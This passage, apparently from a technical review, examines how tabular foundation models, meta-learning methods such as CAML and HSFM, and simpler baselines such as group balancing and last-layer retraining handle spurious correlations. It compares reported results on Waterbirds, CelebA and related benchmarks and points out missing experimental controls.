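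Because the program picks at random, some columns are causes of the label, some are effects of it, and some share a hidden cause with it. TabPFN's training doesn't reward treating them differently. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that standard generators draw the support and query rows from the same process, so whatever predicts the label in the support rows also predicts it in the query rows, as in design A from the section on query design. But whoever writes the program controls every correlation and can make some of them fail.

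### Columns that fail in the query rows

Bouadi and colleagues wrote a generator that does this, called O'PRIOR. It overwrites some columns of a table with new values $x$, much as Harutyunyan and colleagues grafted part of one animal's embedding onto another's:

$$x=\lambda y+\varepsilon\ \text{ in support rows},\qquad x=s\rho\lambda y+\varepsilon\ \text{ in query rows}$$

Here $y$ is the label, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, $\lambda$ is the strength of the link in the support rows, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. In the query rows, $\rho$ (between 0 and 1) weakens the link, and $s$ (either $+1$ or $-1$) reverses it when $s = -1$.

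Suppose half of the borrowers repaid, so the rescaled label is $+1$ for them and $-1$ for the rest. Let $\lambda=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, and let the noise have a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.5$. In the support rows, the sign of the planted column matches the label 97.7% of the time. In the query rows, it matches 84.1% of the time if $s=+1$ and 15.9% if $s=-1$. For a learner that knows $s$ and $\rho$, a value $x$ in a query row changes the log-odds of repayment by

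$$\log\frac{p(x\mid y=+1)}{p(x\mid y=-1)}=\frac{2s\rho\lambda}{\sigma^2}\,x$$

In the support rows, where nothing weakens or reverses the link, the same calculation gives $8x$. The best use of the column in the query rows depends on how often the generator reverses it. If it never does, the evidence is $4x$, so the learner should discount the column by half. If it reverses the column in half of all tables, and the learner can't tell which ones from the support rows, positive and negative evidence cancel out and the learner should ignore the column. Design B has the same effect, although each table has either a weakened or a reversed link.

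Between these cases, the learner should use the column but limit its influence. With reversals in one table in five, no value of $x$ can change the odds by more than a factor of four. A second column that is right 90% of the time changes them by a factor of nine, so the learner should follow it whenever the two disagree.

### The cost on ordinary tables

O'PRIOR plants columns in only some of its tables, so a learner that finds a strong column also has to judge whether it is planted. Suppose half of the strong columns are planted, with $\rho=0.5$ and a random sign, and the other half keep their link in the query rows. Suppose also that the support rows look the same in both cases, and that every table has a second column that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The accuracies on query rows are then:

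| Learner | Strong column stays reliable | Strong column is planted |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the strong column at full strength | 98.8% | 60.6% |
| Ignores the strong column | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Best for the half-and-half mixture | 91.9% | 88.8% |

The best learner for the mixture scores 28 points higher than one that relies entirely on the strong column on tables with a planted column, but seven points lower on the others. A benchmark with only reliable columns would show only the seven-point loss.

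The drawback would be smaller if the learner could recognize planted columns. This may be possible with O'PRIOR, because a planted column is related to the other columns only through the label, whereas a genuine column is often related to them in other ways too. But this difference is specific to O'PRIOR's method and might not help with other shortcuts.

### Accuracy with and without the shift module

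The planted columns come from what Bouadi and colleagues call O'PRIOR's distribution-shift and shortcut-stress module. The module can also add a hidden variable that influences both the label and some columns, rescale columns in the query rows, and make the data drift over time. The hidden variable is meant to teach the model to distinguish genuine signals from confounded ones. However, it affects support and query rows in the same way, so using the confounded columns lowers the query loss.

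To measure what each part of the generator contributes, Bouadi and colleagues trained a small reimplementation of TabPFN on 40,000 tables from each version of O'PRIOR. They tested these models on 52 real classification tasks from two benchmarks, 21 from TabArena and 31 from OpenML-CC18. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, which for a yes/no label is the probability that the model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

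| Generator | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Basic, with shift module | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| Richer | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Richer, with shift module | 0.819 | 0.806 |
| Richer, with realistic data flaws | 0.830 | 0.801 |
| Richer, with both, from easy to hard | 0.819 | 0.825 |

The richer generator combines several kinds of mechanism, such as neural networks and decision trees, within one table. The realistic flaws include missing values and outliers.

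The shift module raised ROC-AUC when the generator was basic and lowered it when the generator was richer. With the richer generator, the study's other two measures, accuracy and macro F1 (which gives every class equal weight), also fell on both benchmarks. The largest drop was in macro F1 on OpenML-CC18, from 0.591 to 0.527. Even with the basic generator, macro F1 on TabArena fell slightly, from 0.556 to 0.540. Bouadi and colleagues conclude that shift training adds an independent gain, but that conclusion rests on the results with the basic generator. They also correctly note that the richer generator improves results when the shift module is already on, but this comparison measures the value of the richer generator, not of the shift module.

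The reversal may occur because the basic generator produces such uniform tables that almost any added variety helps. Once the tables are varied enough, the harm from relying less on strong columns may outweigh that benefit. The small training budget could also be responsible, since each table with an artificial shift replaces an ordinary one. Bouadi and colleagues give a similar explanation for the disappointing results of combining the richer generator with realistic flaws. The results are averages with no measure of variation between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

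The last row of the table adds two things to the row above it, the shift module and a schedule that moves from easy to hard tables. ROC-AUC fell on TabArena and rose on OpenML-CC18, and either addition could have caused these changes.

None of these results shows that O'PRIOR makes a model robust to shortcuts. Bouadi and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't fully capture shifted conditions, and they expect the module to do better in tests that do. Their generator has a separate switch for each kind of shift, but the ablation turns the whole module on or off. A more informative experiment would switch on only the planted columns during training, then test the model on real tables with an added column that stops predicting the label in the query rows. Creating that column by a different method from O'PRIOR's would also test whether the model had merely learned to recognize the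 columns O'PRIOR plants.

### Several environments in one table

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, vary the correlations within a table instead of between its support and query rows. In half of their training tasks, the rows come from two to four related environments. One is the original causal model, and each of the others changes it in one of five ways:

- Three of the changes keep the causal model but sample its rows unevenly. They alter the proportions of the labels, the overall mix of feature values, or the mix within each class. The changes are mild, comparable to moving an even split between two labels to about 72/28.
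- The other two intervene on 5% of the variables, never including the label. One sets each chosen variable to a constant, and the other gives it a new dependence on the same causes.

An intervention can expose a difference between causes and effects. Suppose the label is whether a patient has an infection, and the columns include body temperature and recent contact with infected people. In an environment where treatment holds everyone's temperature constant, temperature no longer indicates infection, but contact still does. A model given rows from environments with and without this treatment could learn that temperature is a less reliable indicator than contact.

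Yet the training loss doesn't require the model to ignore temperature. Each environment makes up the same share of the support rows as of the query rows, so temperature is equally useful in both. The model receives no environment labels, but it may be able to infer the environment from the columns. If the treated patients all have the same temperature, the best learner ignores temperature for them and uses it for everyone else. TAFFY therefore encourages adaptation, as ICRM does, and doesn't prepare the model for a correlation that fails only in the query rows.

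Each table also disturbs few of the possible shortcuts. In a causal model with 40 variables besides the label, each intervention directly changes two, so a table with three intervened environments directly changes at most six. Patel's condition for identifying the label's direct causes is that the environments must disturb every consequence of the label. A single table would rarely meet this condition.

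The mixture nevertheless improved ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues ranked each version of their model against four existing tabular models, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), on TALENT, a large collection of real classification datasets. The average rank was 2.40 without mixed environments and 2.17 with them. Adding a network design that processes the table repeatedly improved the average further, to 2.07.

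They also ran a control experiment to test whether the environments have to be in the same table. They rearranged the rows so that each training table contained only one environment, while training as a whole kept the same variety. The model trained on mixed tables had the better average rank at the end of training. This makes it less likely that the benefit came simply from more varied data, although the comparison covers only ordinary test sets.

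The full TAFFY model had the best average rank on all eleven benchmark collections, ahead of the recent TabPFN-3. Training for variation reduced average accuracy with O'PRIOR's richer generator, but evidently it doesn't have to. However, TAFFY never trains a model to discount a column that predicts well in the support rows, so it avoids the drawback in the borrower example. It also trained on about 25.6 million tables, 640 times as many as each O'PRIOR model, so we can't tell from the two studies whether O'PRIOR's loss would disappear with more training.

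### Links that change over time

A link between a column and the label is easier to handle when it weakens gradually, because the learner can infer the trend from the support rows. Suppose a column matches the label 95% of the time in the first year, 85% in the second and 75% in the third. A learner that knows each row's year can expect about 65% in the fourth and rely on the column less. Without the years, it would see only the average of 85%.

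Helli and colleagues trained Drift-Resilient TabPFN on tables with such trends. A second random causal model takes the time as input and gradually changes the strength of a few links in the causal model that generates the table. The support rows come from earlier periods and the query rows from later ones. Drift-Resilient TabPFN also receives the time of every row, so it can learn to continue a trend beyond the last labelled period. In one synthetic example with two moving clusters of points, it kept moving the boundary between the classes and became less certain in later periods, while ordinary TabPFN mostly kept the old boundary.

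Accuracy in later periods improved much more on synthetic datasets than on real ones:

| Test data | Best competing method | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Eight synthetic datasets, later periods | 66.5% | 75.4% |
| Ten real datasets, later periods | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| Ten real datasets, training periods | 82.2% | 81.4% |

ROC-AUC on the real datasets was practically unchanged in later periods, at 0.822 compared with 0.820. Helli and colleagues suggest that the synthetic datasets contain stronger shifts, while real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate. On held-out rows from the training periods, performance fell by less than a point, which is within the uncertainty of the estimates. In an ablation, a special encoding of time made at most a slight difference, so most of the improvement came from the training tables.

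This approach relies on earlier rows containing signs of later changes. If a bank changed its application form overnight, a link that had been perfectly stable could break, and no trend in the earlier rows would predict it.

### Testing tabular models on Waterbirds

Few studies so far have tested tabular models on known shortcuts. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers nine models, but its three datasets have natural shifts, such as a change of region, and no planted shortcut. The closest test is by Nguyen and colleagues, who treated the numbers in a DINOv2 image embedding as the columns of a table. They gave TabPFN 1,024 labelled Waterbirds images, all from the majority groups, so the background predicted the label perfectly in the support set. TabPFN correctly classified 98.8% of new majority images and 87.1% of minority images.

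A similar test used CelebA. The support set contained only blond men and non-blond women, and the shifted queries contained blond women and non-blond men. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.8%.

A classifier that used only the shortcut would have scored 0% on the shifted images in both tests, so TabPFN mostly used the core features. It can't have learned this from the support rows, which contained no exceptions to the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the embedding probably explains much of this result, since Harutyunyan and colleagues found that DINOv2 represents birds far more clearly than backgrounds. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare TabPFN with an ordinary classifier on the same rows or with a model trained on planted shortcuts, so their results can't show whether training on synthetic tables made TabPFN more or less robust.

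Drift-Resilient TabPFN was less accurate than ordinary TabPFN on the shifted Waterbirds images. Across all 14 datasets tested, its accuracy on shifted data was lower by an average of 1.4 points. Most of these shifts, including the one in Waterbirds, have nothing to do with time, so the model had no trend to follow.

Nguyen and colleagues try to detect such failures rather than prevent them. Their method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a batch of new rows while staying accurate on some labelled ones. If the model can do both unusually easily, the new rows probably differ from the support rows. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms on unshifted data, CALD flagged 99% of the minority-only Waterbirds batches for the model TabICL but only 46% for TabPFN. CALD needs no shortcut labels, but it raised alarms on several datasets where accuracy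 had hardly changed, because it detects unfamiliar rows whether or not the model gets them wrong.

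## Episodes built from the model's own hard cases: CAML and HSFM

Tables can be generated so that any column fails as a shortcut, but a fixed collection of photographs may contain few images in which the shortcut fails, and these have to be found. SPUME searches for them with captions. The model's own behavior can also help find them, because a classifier that relies on the background should be unsure or wrong about a gull in a forest. Two methods from 2026 build their query sets from such hard cases. CAML uses newly labelled examples that are difficult for the model, and HSFM uses the validation images on which a trained classifier has the highest loss.

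### Turning new labels into query sets

CAML is a form of active learning. The model starts with some labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool. A selection rule picks a batch from the pool, a person labels it, and the model trains again. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when the rule picked examples they were uncertain about. These examples included images with atypical backgrounds, which help distinguish the intended task from a shortcut. Models without pretraining gained nothing or lost accuracy.

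Normally, the new labels simply join the old ones. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this wastes them. A hundred informative images have little influence on an average over thousands, and a large network can memorize them without changing its rule. CAML, short for cumulative active meta-learning, instead keeps every batch separate and treats it as a query set. The objective starts as the average loss on the initial labelled set, $L_0$, and gains one term in each round:

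$$L_n(\theta)=L_{n-1}(\theta)+\ell_n\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L_{n-1}(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on the batch from round $n$, and $\eta$ is the size of the inner step. For the first batch, CAML takes a trial step that reduces the loss on the initial set, then measures the loss on the batch. For the second batch, the trial step reduces $L_1$, which includes the loss measured on the first batch. Each later trial step reduces the whole objective accumulated so far. CAML discards the trial weights, as MLDG does.

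The method accumulates across the two batches because the second depends on the first. The selection rule picks the second batch using a model already trained on the first, so the second should contain examples that are still hard for that model. Ordinary meta-learning would treat the two batches as unrelated episodes.

Chew and Wang expand the objective for two rounds and find interaction terms as well as the same kind of dot products as in MLDG, which reward agreement between the gradients of each pair of datasets. The interaction terms favor weights at which a step that would increase the agreement between the initial set and the first batch would also lower the loss on the second batch or increase the second batch's agreement with the earlier data. For example, if the first batch moved the network from backgrounds toward plumage, these terms favor weights at which moving further in that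 direction also helps with the second batch.

It's hard to say how much these terms matter. They are proportional to $\eta^2$ or $\eta^3$, while the ordinary agreement terms are proportional to $\eta$, so these terms are comparatively small when the inner step is small. The expansion also leaves out other terms in $\eta^2$. In practice, CAML ignores second derivatives to save computation, which removes part of the interaction.

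### Gains in minority-group accuracy

The experiments started with 4,500 labelled examples and added batches of 100 until there were 5,000. Chew and Wang used a pretrained ResNet-18 for images and BERT for text, and retrained the network from a fresh start after every round. They compared random selection with three other rules. Confidence picks the examples the model is least confident about, CoreSet picks examples that together cover the pool, and BADGE picks examples whose gradients are large and varied.

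In all four datasets, about 5% or slightly fewer of the examples break the shortcut. The datasets differ from the usual versions. Waterbirds has equal numbers of the two kinds of bird, Dominoes has ten classes and ten digits, and CivilComments has a stronger link between toxicity and mentions of identity. SpuCo combines the birds with small and big dogs photographed indoors or outdoors. The measure is accuracy on all the test examples that break the shortcut. The table compares CAML with the standard pipeline, which adds each batch to the labelled set. The last column gives the informed rule with the largest gain.

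| Dataset | Random selection, standard → CAML | Informed selection, standard → CAML |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.8% → 57.8% | 39.1% → 69.0% (BADGE) |
| Dominoes | 25.4% → 29.1% | 41.0% → 68.8% (CoreSet) |
| CivilComments | 40.1% → 49.2% | 39.1% → 63.1% (CoreSet) |
| SpuCo | 33.4% → 35.3% | 33.5% → 47.8% (BADGE) |

Minority examples made up 3.6% of the queries under random selection, 30.0% under BADGE, 35.8% under Confidence and 54.4% under CoreSet. In the standard pipeline, the extra minority examples helped on Dominoes but made almost no difference on CivilComments, where accuracy stayed between 39% and 41% under every selection rule. That fits Chew and Wang's claim that a small batch has little effect when added to a large labelled set. CAML gained much more from the informed queries than the standard pipeline did, but took about 14 hours per run on Waterbirds, compared with five.

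### Would extra weight do the same?

CAML changes more than the inner step. Every term in its objective is an average, so a batch of 100 examples counts as much as the 4,500 initial ones, and each queried example has 45 times the weight of an initial one. After five rounds, the queried examples are 10% of the labels but have five sixths of the weight. If 5% of the initial examples break the shortcut, minority examples have the following shares of the total weight:

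| Selection rule | Minority share of queries | Share of weight, standard | Share of weight, CAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| BADGE | 30.0% | 7.5% | 25.8% |
| Confidence | 35.8% | 8.1% | 30.7% |
| CoreSet | 54.4% | 9.9% | 46.2% |

With informed selection, CAML therefore gives minority examples three to five times as much weight as the standard pipeline does. Extra weight can substantially improve worst-group accuracy even without episodes. *Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced JTT, which trains a network briefly, collects the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second network on a dataset that repeats those images many times. This raised worst-group accuracy on the usual Waterbirds dataset from 72.6% to 86.7%. Replacing each repeated image with a random one from the same group lowered the result by only 0.7 points, so the mixture of groups mattered much more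 than the particular images.

Random selection partly tests this explanation, because it doesn't favor minority examples. CAML still gained 14 points on Waterbirds and nine on CivilComments with random queries, so extra weight on the minority can't explain those gains. Meta-learning may not explain them either, because each CAML update combines a mini-batch from the initial set with one from every round, which could improve training in other ways. CAML also gained 6.9 points on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with no planted shortcut, so part of its benefit may be unrelated to shortcuts.

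The largest gains with informed selection exceed those with random selection by 12 to 24 points, and upweighting minority examples could account for much of this difference. Chew and Wang's ablations on Dominoes don't show whether it does. CAML's advantage grew with the share of minority examples in the queries and with the number of rounds, but both also upweight the minority. It also grew with stronger weight decay, but strong weight decay helps GroupDRO too, which involves no meta-learning.

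A simple control would set $\eta$ to zero, which would keep the weight on every batch but remove the inner steps, as Li and colleagues did when they tested MLDG without its trial step. A second control would run the rounds as independent episodes to measure what accumulation adds. Chew and Wang include neither control, in the main experiments or the appendix, and compare CAML only with the standard pipeline. They exclude methods that need group labels, but upweighting a queried batch doesn't need any. The results are good evidence for keeping informative queries separate and giving them more influence, but they are weak evidence for the cumulative inner steps until someone runs these controls.

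### Examples that the model gets confidently wrong

CAML also depends on the selection rule finding examples that break the shortcut. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules based on uncertainty miss many of them. A network that relies heavily on backgrounds confidently labels a duck deep in a forest "landbird", so the rule skips that image and may pick a bird on a muddy shore instead.

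Their linear model, which has one core feature and one shortcut, shows the size of the problem. Suppose the shortcut is reversed in 10% of the pool and the noise in each feature has a variance of 1. Reversed examples are closer to the decision boundary on average, because their two features pull in opposite directions. Picking the examples nearest the boundary raises their share, but only to about 21%. The classifier gets 36% of all reversed examples wrong, and those far from the boundary are the least likely to get a label.

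Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues propose first choosing a source of data, such as a camera or a region, by the average uncertainty of its images. On a version of Colored MNIST, this method needed 67 labels to reach a worst-group accuracy of 60%. Picking individual examples by uncertainty needed 350, BADGE needed 505, and random selection never reached 60%. The experiment favored the method because all the images with reversed colors came from one source, and its advantage shrank when the researchers mixed the sources.

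These results are consistent with Chew and Wang's, since informed selection beat random selection in both pairs of experiments. But they suggest that CAML's queries leave out some of the most useful images. CAML could use batches chosen by source without changing its objective.

### HSFM: editing the support set

HSFM (hard-set-guided feature-space meta-learning), by Parast and colleagues, starts from a network already trained with ERM and freezes everything except the final linear layer. It optimizes the feature vectors of the support examples, rather than the starting weights as MAML does, so that they would train a better final layer.

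On Waterbirds, the procedure starts with 16 training images of each class as the support set and repeats these steps 40 times:

1. Find the 64 validation images of each class with the highest loss. These are the query set, or hard set.
2. In the inner loop, take 15 gradient steps that fit the final layer to the support vectors.
3. In the outer loop, measure the loss of the fitted layer on the hard set, and change the support vectors to reduce it. Do this 15 times, rerunning the inner loop each time.
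4. Train the actual final layer for 15 steps on the changed support vectors.

With $H$ for the support vectors and $W'(H)$ for the final layer after the inner loop, the outer update is

$$H\leftarrow H-\eta\,\nabla_H\,\mathcal L_{\text{hard}}\big(W'(H)\big)$$

The two-number bird example from the first section shows the effect. With $a=1$ and $b=2$, the support waterbirds are at $(1,2)$, the landbirds are at $(-1,-2)$, and a gull in a forest is at $(1,-2)$. As in the MAML example, one inner step gives the gull a negative score, which means "landbird". The outer loop reduces the gull's loss by moving the support waterbirds toward $(1,-2)$, and the landbirds remain their mirror image. When the waterbirds are at $(2,0)$, the support vectors no longer contain the background, and the gull's score is positive.

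The gull's loss does not stop the vectors there. If they move on to $(3,-2)$, the classifier treats a forest as a sign of waterbirds and misclassifies a gull on the ocean. Design C has this problem because every query reverses the shortcut. HSFM guards against it by choosing the hard set again in every round. Once the vectors pass $(2,0)$, gulls on the ocean have a higher loss than gulls in forests, so they enter the hard set and push the vectors back.

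Parast and colleagues also fed original and edited vectors into an image generator. In the examples they show, waterbirds moved from water to land, and blond women turned into blond men. This suggests the edits change the shortcut, at least in some images.

### What the validation images contribute

The next table gives HSFM's worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50. DFR refits the final layer on equal numbers of validation images from each group, so it needs those images' group labels for training. HSFM uses group labels only to choose among models.

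| Dataset | Validation set | ERM | DFR | HSFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Half of each class breaks the shortcut | 74.6% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Dominoes | Half of each class breaks the shortcut | 78.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 182 of 3,056 blond people are men | 30.6% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| MetaShift | All 81 images have the test background | 64.1% | 72.8% | 77.2% |

These are large improvements over ERM, and on Waterbirds the method takes less than a minute and a half once the network is trained. But on Waterbirds and Dominoes, the shortcut doesn't predict the label in the validation set. The Waterbirds validation set contains 599 images that break the shortcut, compared with 240 in the much larger training set. Fitting a final layer to such data should reduce reliance on the background even without meta-learning. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*,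 Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) similarly found that simpler methods of refitting the final layer improved worst-group accuracy substantially only when the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the original training data.

CelebA is a better test of selection by loss. Men are 6.0% of the blond people in the validation set, about the same as in the training set. HSFM takes the 256 blond images with the highest loss, and if these included all 182 men, the men's share would rise to 71%. HSFM must therefore rely heavily on high loss to find exceptions. Hill and colleagues call this implicit group balancing, and it doesn't require edited support vectors. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024), for instance, refits the final layer directly on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples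 from each class.

The MetaShift results give some evidence that the editing itself helps. The training images show cats on sofas or beds and dogs on benches or bikes, while the test images show both animals on shelves. The hard set is meant to have 64 images per class, but the validation set has only 34 cats and 47 dogs, so every image is included and HSFM's 4.4-point advantage over DFR can't come from picking difficult cases. Parast and colleagues suggest that 81 images are too few to train on but enough to guide changes to other examples. But all 81 come from the test background, and such images might not be available in a real deployment.

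Their ablations vary the number of inner steps and the size of the support set. On Waterbirds, accuracy was high with ten or more inner steps and much lower with one or five. The number of steps also controls how long the actual final layer trains, so the low results may only reflect too little training. On CelebA, a support set of 250 images did best. Parast and colleagues think that a larger set dilutes the signal from the minority, yet their main CelebA experiment used 1,024 images per class. Neither ablation replaces the hard set with random validation images or trains the final layer on the unedited hard set. Those comparisons would show how much of the benefit comes from the editing and how much from the choice of images.

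Using group labels to choose the model may also matter a great deal. Choosing JTT's settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.7% to 62.5%, below ERM. HSFM has at least as many settings to choose, and their best values differ between datasets.

Selecting by loss has the advantage that nobody has to name the shortcut. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this on images with two shortcuts, the color and the style of a small picture below the object to classify, but labeled only the style. Methods that used less group information better reduced reliance on both shortcuts. The images still have to include cases where each shortcut fails, but nobody has to identify those cases.

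### Mislabelled hard cases

An example can have a high loss because its label is wrong. If 10% of the labels in the Waterbirds validation set were flipped, about 47 landbirds on land would be labeled "waterbird". Both the bird and the background contradict that label, so these images would probably have higher losses than any real waterbird on land. They could fill most of the 64 places for waterbirds in the hard set, and HSFM would edit its support vectors to fit the wrong labels.

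Experiments on related methods suggest this is a serious risk. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* tests AFR, which refits the final layer with more weight on held-out examples that the network gets wrong. With 10% of the training labels flipped, AFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.3% to 58.7%, and with 30% flipped it was 52.9%. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports the same weakness in JTT. To address it, the paper's method gives extra weight only to groups that a simple rule can describe, such as waterbirds on land. Mislabeled examples scattered through the data don't form such a group.

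*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), however, gives some evidence that selecting high-loss examples can help even when some labels are wrong. Its method repeatedly selects such examples during training, and with 10% or 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 flipped, it still did better than giving extra weight to random examples. The paper attributes this to repeated selection, which favors minority examples because their losses stay high while those of mislabelled examples vary erratically. HSFM also renews its hard set, but the same may not hold for it. Its features are frozen and it never trains directly on the validation images, so a mislabelled image could keep a high loss in every round.

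Checking the hard set's labels by hand may be the most practical protection. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small clean set to guide the weights of a larger one, and flipping up to 40% of the larger set's labels reduced worst-group accuracy only slightly. HSFM's validation set has the same guiding role, and the hard set for Waterbirds is only 128 images in each round.

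CAML is less exposed to labelling errors because it picks examples before they have labels, so a wrong label can't cause an example to be picked. But a half-hidden bird is hard for people as well as networks to identify, so the selected images may contain more labelling errors than average. CAML would give each mislabelled image 45 times the weight of an initial example.

### When no example breaks the shortcut

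Both methods can use only the exceptions that exist in their data. If the validation set had no waterbirds on land, HSFM would still find 64 waterbirds with a high loss, perhaps ducks half hidden by reeds. The water behind them would match the correct label, so the outer loop would train the final layer to use the background more, as in design A but with harder images. CAML would have the same problem if every waterbird in its pool were on water, however many rounds of labelling it went through. The paper on optimal transport reweighting, whose method also relies on a validation set to represent the minority, lists groups entirely missing from the validation set as an open problem.

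## Comparison with simpler methods

Meta-learning episodes take effort to design and often a lot of computing time, so they should offer something that simpler methods don't. The main alternatives are balancing the groups in the training data, retraining only the last layer of a network, and generating pictures of the same object on other backgrounds. On Waterbirds, HSFM scored less than a point higher than DFR, which has no inner or outer loop.

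### Balancing the groups

If the four groups are equally large, the background no longer predicts the label. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested two ways to arrange this. Subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in all, and throws away 95% of the training set. Reweighting keeps every image $i$ but draws it with a probability that depends on the size $n_{g_i}$ of its group:

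$$P(i)=\frac{1}{4\,n_{g_i}}$$

The network then sees each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land.

On Waterbirds, subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, reweighting 87.6% and GroupDRO 87.1%. These differences are within the variation between runs. On MultiNLI, GroupDRO reached 78.0%, while neither subsampling nor reweighting exceeded 70%. Only about 7% of MultiNLI's sentence pairs contain a negation word, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing the data gives up too much of it to remove such a mild shortcut.

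Training on 224 images can work as well as training on 4,795 because a large network can fit every image, and once it has, the weights on the images hardly matter. For a linear classifier that can separate the classes, training without regularization converges to the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends only on the images closest to it, whatever their weights. Subsampling removes many of those images, so it moves the boundary. Sagawa and colleagues found a matching pattern in their 2020 experiments, where increasing model size raised worst-group error with reweighting and lowered it with subsampling. Reweighting therefore needs early stopping or a strong weight penalty, as GroupDRO does. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed neither, average worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by 12 points with reweighting and by 1.5 points with subsampling.

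Any method that shows the network more minority images should have to beat this baseline. That includes SPUME and CAML, whose gains may come partly from rebalancing.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network on Waterbirds without any minority images, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray, the same network scored 94%. It had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

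DFR refits only the network's last layer, using a set with the same number of images from each group. The smallest validation groups in Waterbirds have 133 images each, so a balanced set has about 530 images for fitting weights on 2,048 features. A penalty removes many of the features, and DFR averages ten fits on different balanced subsets. In the two-number bird example, SPUME would shrink the background feature $b$ itself, whereas DFR leaves $b$ unchanged and gives it a weight near zero.

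The result depends heavily on which images and labels are available:

| Last layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| DFR, balanced validation images | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| DFR, balanced training images | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Original ERM layer, same paper | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| DFR without group labels, from Zheng and colleagues | 77.4% | 46.0% |
| Original ERM layer, from Zheng and colleagues | 66.4% | 45.7% |

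On CelebA, DFR without group labels is no better than ERM. Most blond people in the unbalanced images are women, so the retrained last layer can relearn the same shortcut. The low score on Waterbirds is harder to explain, because the validation set already splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water. Sampling equal numbers of the two kinds from it would give nearly balanced groups without background labels. The low score may come from refitting on training images or from choosing hyperparameters by average accuracy.

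Training images work less well than validation images for refitting the last layer, even with group labels, probably because the network has already memorized them. When Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority group out of training until they refit the last layer, accuracy on CelebA rose from 80.7% to 89.0%.

DFR can't add features that the network never learned. Without pretraining on a large image collection, it reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

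### Generating new backgrounds

Balancing and last-layer retraining both need real images that break the shortcut. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, make their own:

1. An object detector finds the bird, and a second model traces its outline.
2. An image generator fills in everything outside the outline. It does this four times per image, with prompts for an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest.
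3. The network learns to give similar vectors to two versions of the same bird and different vectors to different birds.
4. The network then trains on the class labels, at first with equal weight on every group and later with GroupDRO.

In the bird example, a gull has the feature vector $(a,b)$ on the ocean and $(a,-b)$ in the forest. The two vectors match only if $b$ is zero, so step 3 penalizes the background feature directly. Step 2 also produces more than 2,000 new pictures of waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the original training set.

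This method reached 92.5% on Waterbirds, but Yadav and colleagues list ordinary GroupDRO at 91.6%, so the generated images seem to add little when the same group labels are available. Without step 3, accuracy was 89.6%, below GroupDRO. Using a single learning rate for the whole network lowered it further, to 85.8%, so training details matter a great deal.

The advantage was larger on MetaShift, where the method scored 81.7%, compared with 72.8% for DFR and 67.1% for GroupDRO. In a test with foxes and wolves, the prompts left out the two test contexts, autumn scenes and dim light. The method scored 87.4% there and DFR scored 87.3%. This is a better result for the method than it looks, because the validation images that DFR normally uses came from the test contexts.

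Someone still has to know that the background is the shortcut, and an image generator has to be able to replace it. Changing the background wouldn't remove the link between gender and hair color in CelebA. Parast and colleagues also report that DDB, another method based on an image generator, had difficulty producing useful pictures for Dominoes, whose images are artificial and low-resolution.

### Waterbirds scores side by side

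The next table lists scores for these methods and the episodic ones. It leaves out CAML, which used a different version of the dataset.

| Method | Backbone | Information about the shortcut in training | Information for model selection | Worst-group accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | None | Average accuracy | 66.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| ERM | ResNet-50 | None | None | 74.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
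| ERM | ResNet-50 | None | Group labels | 85.5% | Idrissi and colleagues |
| GroupDRO | ResNet-50 | Group labels | Group labels | 87.1% | Idrissi and colleagues |
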